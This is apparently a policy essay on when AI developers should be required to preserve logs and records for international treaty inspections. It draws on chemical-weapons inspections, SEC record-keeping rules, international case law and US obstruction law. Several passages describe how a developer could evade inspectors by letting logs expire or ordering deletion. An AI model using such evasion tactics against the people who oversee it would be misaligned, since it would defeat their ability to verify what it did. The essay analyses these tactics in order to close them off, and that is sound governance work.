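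The closest existing arrangement to an AI inspection agreement is a voluntary American one. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the result a "self-regulatory framework". The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Those auditors will work for the companies, and the commitment gives other governments no right to send their own.

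### Proposals that rely on records

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements and lists challenge inspections in six of them. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban very large training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

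Under the draft, any member state may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which needs the Council's approval by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

Several parts of the draft depend on records. Before a medium-sized training run, a government must report the training code and data to the agreement's technical body. While countries move their chips into monitored facilities, they must give inspectors timely access to relevant records. But the draft doesn't require anyone to preserve records. It forbids countries to destroy AI chips, even broken ones, without supervision, but has no similar rule for logs or messages. A developer could therefore delete last month's logs on its regular schedule and then give inspectors prompt access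 to the rest.

The nearest substitute for a duty to preserve is a ban on "deliberate concealment measures" that impede national technical means, which are satellites, intercepted signals and other ways of gathering information from a distance. A purge meant to defeat foreign intelligence might breach that ban, but routine auto-deletion would not. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, so the annexes could still include such a duty.

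*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors read the activity logs of AI chips, examine records of large training runs and interview staff. It names "doctoring logs" as a way to defeat an inspection, but does not discuss logs that expire before the inspectors arrive or propose a duty to preserve them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing such a duty in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One of their checks is to re-run part of a declared computation and see whether the result matches, which requires the original training data or user prompts. They therefore discuss storing this material, and suggest that perhaps days might be long enough, especially when the checks find no discrepancy. That could work if someone checks the data continuously, but it is much too short for a challenge inspection,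 because the suspicion that prompts one may take months to form.

### Five days at a chemical site

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Part X of its Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The annex binds states as firmly as the main text does, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The inspected state must receive notice at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. With that minimum notice, the deadlines are as follows.

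| Hours after the state receives the request | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the edge of the site |
| 120 | The inspectors get access inside it |

The long wait before access allows up to 72 hours to negotiate the site's boundary. Inspectors get access sooner to most facilities the state has already declared. They must reach these facilities within 24 hours of entering the country, and a briefing of up to three hours follows, so they could be inside 39 hours after the request.

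Part X requires some new records but does not require anyone to preserve those that existed when the request arrived. The state must log, photograph or film the vehicles that leave, or let the inspectors do so. Staff must brief the inspectors on which records are available. The state may even remove sensitive papers from offices and log off computers to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it withheld has nothing to do with the suspected breach.

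These rules suit chemical evidence, because moving heavy equipment takes a vehicle, and samples of soil, air or waste may reveal what a plant made even after a clean-up. But an AI developer can delete a log without anything passing the gate. An employee could also walk out with a hard drive, because Part X exempts departing staff and their personal cars from inspection. The draft AI treaty would address the hard drive problem by allowing inspectors to check people as they leave, but it would not stop an administrator from erasing the files remotely.

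### How many hours of records survive

The effect of a delay is easy to calculate. Suppose that software erases every record when it reaches a fixed age, the retention period R. When a request arrives, the records from the previous R hours still exist. If a litigation hold, or its equivalent under a treaty, takes effect h hours later, the software has erased the oldest h hours of those records in the meantime. The amount that survives from before the request, in hours, is

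max(0, R − h).

| Retention period | Hold after 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 2 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | None | None | None |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 6 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| 30 days | 29.5 days | 29 days | 28 days | 25 days |

Two days is a realistic delay for a willing company. Google needed about that long to stop erasing chats after agreeing to do so, and OpenAI described changing its deletion systems as months of work. During a two-day delay, a developer with Google's old 24-hour setting would lose every earlier chat, while one that kept chats for 30 days would lose only the oldest two days' worth. The last column shows what would happen if the hold began only when inspectors gained access on the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable.

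The formula leaves out backups, which may preserve more records, and manual deletion, which may leave fewer. Under the formula, a record already A hours old when the request arrives survives only if A + h is less than R. If a suspicious training run ended 40 days before the request and the developer keeps logs for 30 days, even an instant hold saves none of the logs from that run.

### Starting at the request

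A duty that begins when the request arrives has the great advantage of certainty, because everyone can see the time on the message. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation's head must also acknowledge a request within an hour to the state that made it. The burden of such a duty is light, because companies that are not the subject of a request can go on deleting data as usual.

A duty that begins only when a request arrives does not prevent earlier deletion. A developer could set its logs to expire after an hour and still comply fully once a request came. It knows what it has done and can choose a short retention period long before anyone becomes suspicious, even though it does not control the date of an inspection the way Rambus controlled when it sued.

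The request may also come later than it needs to. Under the draft AI treaty, a state with a concern may first raise it with the other state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Suppose the explanation takes the full five days and the Council then immediately calls for an inspection. If the hold begins only then, a developer that keeps logs for seven days will have just two days of logs from before it could have known of the concern. If the hold had begun with the first notice, and the government had passed that notice on immediately, the developer would still have all seven days of those logs.

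The duty should therefore start with the first written notice of concern, which is as easy to date as the request itself. The exchange of letters would warn a cheating developer whether or not it started a duty. A state that fears the developer will delete evidence could apparently skip the exchange, because the draft also allows it to ask the Council directly for an inspection.

Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China, as members, would each learn of a proposed inspection on their own territory before the 24-hour period began, and could block it. Treating the proposal as notice would stop them from using that time to let records expire.

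A rival could abuse this duty by sending requests just to disrupt a company or make it accumulate sensitive data. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country is weak protection, because 20 evenly spaced requests would arrive about every 18 days. If all of them concerned one developer and each froze deletion for a month, that developer would never return to normal deletion. The agreement would need to end each hold on a set date unless the inspectors ask for more time, and it would need a way to reject bad requests. Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council stop a frivolous or abusive inspection within 12 hours.

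### Starting when a request is foreseeable

A treaty could deal with early deletion by borrowing the American test of reasonable anticipation. For example, a developer that learned of a credible whistleblower complaint would have to stop deleting records even if no government had written to it yet.

The test works in the United States because a judge can later work out what a company expected, often from internal documents the judge orders it to produce. An inspection agreement may have no such judge. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council decides whether a country has broken the rules, so a finding that an American developer should have foreseen a request would need American consent.

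It is also unclear whose expectations should count. A government may learn from diplomats or spies that another state suspects a company in the government's own country, and it may have good reasons not to tell the company. If the government's knowledge starts the duty, the company can breach it without knowing that it is under suspicion. If only the company's knowledge counts, the government can delay the duty by not telling the company.

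A leading AI company in a country open to 20 challenge inspections a year would always have reason to expect one. If the duty to preserve were read strictly, the company could never delete anything relevant, which would be the most expensive result. A lenient reading would let it delete data until it had a specific warning, which is closer to the American rule that a general possibility of litigation is not enough to trigger the duty. States would argue over which reading was right whenever inspectors found logs missing, and each would have an incentive to choose the one that hurt its rival.

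Reasonable anticipation is therefore a poor main trigger for a treaty between rivals. It could still be useful in domestic law, where a regulator and a court can enforce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes search warrants among 28 possible ways to check compliance with research limits, and a warrant could produce the kind of internal evidence that decided the Rambus cases. A treaty could also list specific events that start the duty, such as an order to pause a training run. The list would cover fewer cases than a general test but leave much less to dispute.

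### Keeping records whether or not anyone asks

Under a standing duty to keep records for years, the date of a request hardly matters, because a hold that takes effect two days late would lose almost no records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has imposed such a duty since 1948 on broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The current text of Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep their business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years and some core accounting records for six.

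The rule also requires firms to store electronic records either in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, with enough information to recreate the original. Firms must also be ready to hand over records to SEC staff immediately. For an AI developer, the trail of changes and deletions would be the natural counterpart of the vehicle log at a chemical site.

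None of this stops people from talking on channels that aren't preserved. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. It admitted that employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that the firm had preserved none of these messages. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 other firms for similar failures.

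The fines show that a standing duty makes violations easier to prove but does not always prevent them. The SEC needed to show only that the firms had failed to keep messages they were required to keep. It did not have to prove that anyone had foreseen a lawsuit or meant to hide evidence, questions that the judges in the Rambus and Google cases had to decide. But these practices spread through large, closely regulated firms that had known the rule for decades. Anyone drafting an AI agreement should expect the same, particularly for informal conversations. A standing duty would work better for automatically generated logs, because engineers cannot move a large training job to a personal phone as they can a conversation.

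The cost of a duty to preserve depends mainly on which records it covers. According to a justification of Rule 17a-4 reproduced in omb.report's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), any prudent firm would keep most of the required records anyway. AI developers similarly have their own reasons to keep training data, which they reuse and need for fixing faults, but they have less reason to keep users' conversations.

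Storage itself is cheap, even for conversations. Baker and colleagues compared the price of keeping a byte of text for a month with the price of processing it on a large AI model. Assuming a $90 two-terabyte drive that lasts a year, they calculated that a month's storage adds about 0.02 per cent to the cost of running the model. On the same assumptions, three years of storage would add about 0.7 per cent. These figures leave out security, engineering and legal work, which would probably cost far more than the drives.

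The retention period needed depends on how slowly suspicion develops. Suppose a prohibited training run lasts 90 days, another state discovers it 60 days after it ends, and deletion stops six days later. A log from the first day of the run would then be 156 days old. A six-month retention period would preserve that log, at a storage cost of roughly 0.1 per cent on the same assumptions, but a 30-day period would not. These durations are invented, and a well-hidden run could take longer to find. Even so, a period of months is a more sensible starting point than the period of days that suits continuous checks.

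Inspectors would rely heavily on such an archive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, the logs may be the only record of what the chips were doing.

The main danger of a standing duty is the archive itself. It would pose the same privacy risks as the 2025 order to OpenAI, but indefinitely, and a government could use it to spy on its own citizens. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk:

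- exempting customers who use only small amounts of data
- letting large customers store their own data and submit it when asked
- keeping encrypted data in the country it comes from
- saving only a random sample, which the verifier selects without seeing the contents

Sampling is the most attractive of these for ordinary conversations, though it would be useless for finding one particular exchange.

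A developer can sometimes keep the means to recreate a record instead of the record itself. Rule 17a-4 already allows this for reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts. A firm may recreate such a report on request, but if changes to its software prevent this, it must hand over the settings that originally produced the report. Similarly, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running part of a training process to check how a developer trained a model. The developer would have to keep the code, data and random numbers used in the original run, but not every intermediate result.

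Another possibility is to store proof of what a record contained somewhere the developer cannot reach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that passes between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. Each fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. Inspectors could use it to check that a stored file was genuine, or to notice that one was missing, but they could not rebuild the missing file from it.

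The best design would probably combine a standing duty with a broader one triggered later. Developers would always keep a few kinds of machine-made records for some months, including chip logs, training code and settings, and approvals of large runs. The first written notice of concern would start a broader hold covering messages and anything else relevant to the accusation. Developers could still delete chats before that notice, but they could no longer lawfully erase the basic history of their training runs before anyone had time to ask about it.

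### From a treaty to a company's servers

A treaty binds states, but companies hold most of the records of AI development, so each state has to turn the treaty's duty into domestic law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires states to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing what the treaty forbids, and to back this with criminal law. According to a legal text on the database Indian Kanoon, each country also has to designate a National Authority to deal with the treaty organisation, and India expected to collect data continuously from industrial units across the country.

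The United States passed an implementing act for the convention in 1998, and Commerce Department regulations added detail. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues follows this pattern. It would have each country create or empower an agency to deal with researchers and penalise prohibited research, and pass whatever laws the penalties require. Countries could create a duty to preserve in the same way. A statute would set out what developers must keep and for how long, and would let the agency order a wider hold.

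The statute would also have to take priority over zero data retention agreements and privacy law. Without an express exception, a company that received a treaty hold could face the same conflict that OpenAI described in the copyright litigation.

Cloud providers need separate treatment because a developer may not control the machines that hold its logs. Under the SEC rule in the eCFR, an outside company that stores a broker-dealer's records must generally file a signed promise with the SEC that the records belong to the firm and that it will let officials examine them. If the firm can reach its records without the provider's help, the provider may instead sign a narrower promise to assist within its ability and not to obstruct access. In both cases, the firm remains responsible if records are missing.

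An AI agency could require similar promises, but the developer's cloud provider would also have to promise to stop deletion when told to. The SEC's version mainly covers access to records that the firm already has to keep. Without the added promise, a notice that passes through several offices could arrive too late. Suppose a government takes six hours to alert its agency, the agency takes six to reach the developer, the developer takes 12 to reach its cloud provider, and the provider takes 24 to change its settings. Deletion stops after 48 hours. If the agency contacts the developer and the provider at the same time, deletion stops after 36 hours, which is still too late to preserve any records from before the process began if the log keeps entries for only 24 hours. If the provider has a tested switch that works in an hour, deletion stops after 13 hours, and 11 hours of those earlier records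 survive.

The provider's computers may also be in a different country from the developer. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They drafted their research ban so that each of the three states would be responsible for what happens on its own territory. A duty to preserve would need to cover each state's territory too. The developer's home state can order the company to save any logs it controls, but if the provider alone controls them, the state that hosts the provider may be the only one able to stop their deletion. If that state has not joined the agreement, the developer's home state should require the developer to keep a second copy there.

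## What could follow if records disappear before inspectors arrive

An American judge can order a company to explain a loss of records, decide whether it was intentional, and let a jury count it against the company. International inspectors would have none of these powers unless a treaty granted them. They could report that the records were gone, but another body would have to decide the consequences.

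An adverse inference matters only if somebody has to rule on the dispute and the other evidence leaves the answer open. In two of the three Google cases, the other evidence already settled the answer. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would make the ruling, and the accused state might sit on it. The Council could also put off its decision, whereas a court must eventually rule.

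International tribunals have nevertheless ruled against states on incomplete evidence.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the strait between Corfu and Albania, along a channel the Royal Navy had already swept for mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same Albanian waters.

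In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible for the mine explosions. Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen sailors loading mines onto the ships at Sibenik, and that the ships had left port a few days before the explosions. The Court thought this too weak to support "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State", and it never established who had laid the mines.

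Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court refused to presume this just because the mines were in Albanian waters, and it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state's exclusive control over its territory often prevents the victim of a wrong from getting direct proof. The Court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided they left no room for reasonable doubt.

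The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards two British cruisers that May. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. The experts also sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there heard it from 1,800 metres away. Albania had protested about the British minesweeping but not about the minefield, and had opened no inquiry. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions because Albania had known of the mines and had not warned the ships.

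Judge Zoričić disagreed. He thought a new and inexperienced government might behave oddly without being guilty, and that the experts had assumed normal lookouts and weather even though nobody knew the date. A state accusing an AI developer would face the same objection, since a company may also react badly to an inspection request out of confusion.

The judgment helps an inspecting state less than the phrase "more liberal recourse" suggests. The Court drew its inference from evidence it had, and it inferred nothing from Britain's refusal to produce documents. The commander of the *Volage* had reported studying Albania's coastal defences "with reference to XCU", a set of naval orders. The Court asked for the orders, which might have shown that the ships were on a reconnaissance mission, but Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court relied instead on how the ships had behaved and found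 that their passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

Britain had also swept the strait in November against Albania's clearly expressed wishes. It argued that it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them without trace. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, and it warned that only the most powerful states could use such a right to intervene. So a state could hardly justify seizing an AI developer's logs abroad by saying it feared the developer would delete them.

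### Canada's refusal to disclose an aircraft deal

In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body considered a state that refused to disclose information it apparently had. Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional aircraft, and wanted to know the terms on which a Canadian export agency had financed a deal with a customer, ASA. Canada refused to tell Brazil or the panel hearing the dispute, arguing that Brazil first had to establish a case and that the panel's procedures did not protect business secrets well enough.

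The Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel may need information to decide whether a party has established a case. Canada had itself proposed the confidentiality procedures, and the panel had changed them in only one respect. Under the relevant rule, a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request. The Appellate Body read "should" as a duty, because otherwise any party could stop a panel from finding the facts.

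It also confirmed that when a party refuses to provide information, a panel may infer that the information would hurt that party. It described this inference as a reasonable conclusion from the facts rather than a punishment. For support, it cited an annex to the subsidies agreement that covers a different class of dispute. Under the annex, panels "should draw adverse inferences" when a party does not cooperate, and they may fill gaps in the record with the best information otherwise available.

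Brazil still lost the point because the panel had found too little other evidence of a subsidy to justify the inference. The Appellate Body said it "might well have concluded" the opposite, but saw no legal error and let the finding stand. If a tribunal may draw an inference but never has to, a state with something to hide may decide that refusal is worth the risk. An AI agreement could reduce this temptation by requiring decision-makers to give reasons whenever they decline to draw an inference.

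The ruling is a weaker precedent for records that no longer exist. The Appellate Body assumed that Canada had the information because Canada never indicated otherwise. A state whose developer had let its logs expire could truthfully say it had nothing to produce.

### Lost documents in arbitration

Arbitration is a private process in which the parties agree to let a tribunal settle their dispute. Under the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), the tribunal may infer that a missing document was unfavourable to a party if that party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce it. This applies if the tribunal ordered the party to produce the document, or if the other side requested it and the party did not object in time.

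But a party may object that the document no longer exists, and it needs to show only a "reasonable likelihood" of loss or destruction. In a commentary on the rules, the International Bar Association (2021) explains that it may be impossible to prove a loss with certainty. The provision makes no exception for documents that the objecting party destroyed. A tribunal might decide that deliberate destruction is not a satisfactory explanation, and it can make a party pay more of the costs for acting in bad faith. An AI agreement that borrowed these rules should state that a party cannot excuse itself by proving that it erased the evidence.

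According to the commentary, a party asking for an inference should specify exactly what the tribunal ought to infer and why. Arbitrators also have some reason to be cautious. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017) notes that most arbitration rules and laws do not mention the power to draw adverse inferences, and that the losing party may challenge an award that relies on one. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid disputes over whether the power exists by granting it expressly.

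### Four responses to one set of missing logs

Suppose two states, Norland and Sudland, have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs. Their developers must stop deleting records as soon as they receive notice of an inspection. Sudland learns that a data centre belonging to Tarn, a developer in Norland, used far more electricity in the spring than its declared work required. It requests an inspection, and Tarn gets 24 hours' notice. When the inspectors arrive, the logs of the spring training run are gone.

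In the first version, Tarn's software has for years erased logs once they are 90 days old. The spring logs reach that age overnight, and nobody remembers to stop the software. In the second version, Tarn normally keeps its logs for a year, but an executive reads the notice and orders an engineer to cut the period to 90 days, which erases the same logs.

The agreement could provide for any of four responses, or combine them.

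| Response | Logs expire by default | Logs expire by order |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the loss as a breach in itself | Breach, with a modest penalty | Breach, with a severe penalty |
| Permit an inference that the run was too large | Adds little to the electricity data | Adds a lot to the electricity data |
| Presume that the run was too large unless Norland disproves it | Too harsh on a careless but innocent developer | Reasonable, if limited to what the logs would have shown |
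| Give inspectors access to other evidence | Appropriate | Appropriate |

Treating the loss as a breach is the easiest response to apply, because Sudland has to show only that Tarn received the notice and that the logs existed then and are now gone. But a guilty developer may prefer that penalty. If Tarn would lose its chips for an illegal training run but only pay a fine for a missing log, it is better off deleting the log. The penalty for ordered deletion therefore has to be roughly as severe as the penalty for the violation it may conceal.

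An inference goes further, because Sudland can use it to establish the violation itself. In the first version, the software would have erased innocent logs too, so Sudland's case depends almost entirely on the electricity data. In the second, the order suggests that the executive feared what the logs would show, but that may have been a trade secret or an unrelated offence. Sudland should therefore have to name the fact it wants inferred and point to other evidence for it, in line with the commentary on the arbitration rules. Here it could ask for an inference that the run exceeded the limit, but not that Tarn was building a weapon.

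With a presumption, Norland loses if neither side can prove its case. It might rebut the presumption with the data centre's job schedules, or by re-running part of the training from saved code and data. But if Tarn carelessly lost its only records of a lawful run, Norland may be unable to prove that it was lawful. Under the Corfu judgment, a state's control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof, so states would have to agree to a presumption in advance. The fairest rule would reserve the presumption for deliberate deletion.

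Wider access is the least risky response, because it requires no finding about guilt or motive. Inspectors could obtain the electricity meter's records and the cloud provider's copies, examine the finished model, and interview the engineer who changed the setting. A developer that planned its deletion well may have destroyed some of this evidence too. Sudland might use the loss of the logs as an excuse to learn more about a competitor, so the agreement should list the additional sources beforehand.

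The best combination is probably to apply the first and last responses automatically in both versions. An inference should require other evidence of the violation, and a presumption should require proof that someone ordered the deletion.

### When a company deletes and a state answers

Norland's government may say that it knew nothing about Tarn's deletion. Under the Corfu judgment, a state is not automatically assumed to know what happens on its territory, but other states may ask it for an explanation, and it cannot simply plead ignorance. It may also have to describe how it used its powers to investigate. In the Corfu case, Albania's failure to hold an inquiry counted against it.

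Norland's response would therefore be important evidence of whether its government took part. If it immediately seizes Tarn's backups, questions the executive and shares the results, there is little reason to suspect that it did. If it does nothing for a month, suspicion is reasonable. In either case, the loss of the logs should still count as Norland's breach, because only Norland can regulate Tarn. Governments would have little reason to prevent their companies from deleting records if they faced no consequences for it.

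Intent would be harder to establish than in an American court. Inspectors might find out when the retention period changed and whose account changed it, but the executive may have given the order aloud. The Council may also disagree along national lines about what the facts mean. Neutral experts could help by establishing the facts first. In the Corfu case, the Court appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and two of them travelled to Albania to run the tests. A similar panel of engineers, with no member from Norland or Sudland, could report on Tarn's systems by majority vote. The Council could still argue about the consequences, but Norland would find it harder to deny that someone had changed the setting an hour after the notice arrived.

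### Secrets and false accusations

Norland may have a good reason to keep the logs from Sudland, because the logs could reveal valuable training methods or military work. Under the arbitration rules, a tribunal can excuse a party from producing commercial or government secrets if it finds the reasons "compelling". It can also protect a secret without excluding the whole document. It can order a redacted copy, restrict the document to the parties' lawyers where the law allows, or, in exceptional cases, appoint an independent expert to read it and report without revealing its contents.

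Secrecy can justify withholding a log but not erasing it, since Tarn could have sealed a copy until the two states agreed on who might read it. If Norland then rejected every safeguard, including a neutral expert, its excuse would look as weak as Canada's.

Mistakes are a more serious problem, because a false finding could shut down an innocent company or damage relations between rival powers. The proof required should depend on what the finding leads to. Let *p* be the probability that Tarn broke the limit, *F* the cost of acting against Tarn if it is innocent, and *M* the cost of failing to act if it is guilty. Acting is the better choice if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that

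*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If wrongly closing the data centre would be three times as bad as missing a violation, Sudland should be more than 75 per cent sure of a violation before it demands closure. If the response is a second inspection, and an unnecessary one would be only a tenth as bad as a missed violation, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that the response always prevents the harm, and another inspection might find nothing. Still, logs that expired by default could easily justify another inspection without coming close to justifying closure.

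Nobody can measure these costs precisely, and the two states may estimate them very differently. A government that fears a forbidden training run could cause a global catastrophe will set *M* very high and want to act on slight evidence, while one that regards the same run as an ordinary commercial project will demand much stronger proof. Negotiators should therefore agree on the standard of proof for each consequence before anyone makes an accusation.

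### Prosecuting the person who gave the order

A penalty against Norland may not deter an executive who fears losing a job or a fortune, but criminal law can punish that person directly. If Tarn were an American company, the most relevant offence would be section 1519 of title 18, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011). It carries up to 20 years in prison for knowingly destroying a record with intent to obstruct "any matter within the jurisdiction of any department or agency of the United States". It also covers destruction in "contemplation" of such a matter, so a person may commit the crime before an investigation begins. The executive in the second version might be guilty, but nobody in the first version intended to obstruct anything.

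A treaty organisation is not an American agency, so an inspection that only foreign inspectors conducted would probably fall outside section 1519. The argument for prosecution is much stronger if an American agency administers the inspection. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, inspectors need authorisation from the US government's National Authority, and an FBI agent must accompany each team. If Congress used the same model for AI, a prosecutor could argue that deleting the logs obstructed the agency's own work.

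Courts have read similar wording broadly in cases about false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 913* describes a case in which the court held that lies to a state-chartered subcontractor concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, because the Labor Department could regulate how the organisation's funds were used. An AI inspection might have a closer connection to an agency, but defendants would probably contest this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerns a dispute over how a trial judge explained this part of section 1519 to the jury.

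Shipping is a useful comparison because American prosecutors already punish false records that conceal breaches of international pollution treaties. The chief engineer of the *ASL Singapore* admitted giving the Coast Guard false oil record books in New Orleans in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The books hid that the crew had dumped oily water through a portable pump and hose. In a separate case involving section 1519, the department listed a maximum of 20 years in prison for obstruction. A management company charged in that case over an inaccurate record book faced at most five years' probation and a fine. Both cases involved the Coast Guard, so prosecutors did not have to rely on obstruction of a purely international body.

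Congress could avoid the jurisdiction problem by creating a specific offence. The chemical weapons act already makes it unlawful to willfully "disrupt, delay, or otherwise impede an inspection" that it authorises, and erasing logs after receiving notice would plausibly qualify. But other parts of the act would suit AI badly:

- The notice of a challenge inspection must include appropriate evidence or reasons from the requesting state, which could tell Tarn which logs to erase.
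- The owner may refuse consent for any reason, and the government then needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Logs could expire while a judge considers the application.
- Inspections do not cover research data unless the convention requires it, and a developer might argue that training logs are research data.
- The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

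An AI statute should therefore require the message announcing an inspection to order the developer to stop deleting records, before anyone argues about consent or secrecy. It should also make destroying the records a crime, even if the inspection never takes place.

These laws work only if the developer's own government is willing to enforce them. If Norland's government secretly welcomed the deletion, it would not want to prosecute Tarn's executive. Sudland could not force it to, but could ask the neutral experts to record Norland's refusal to investigate alongside the other evidence.
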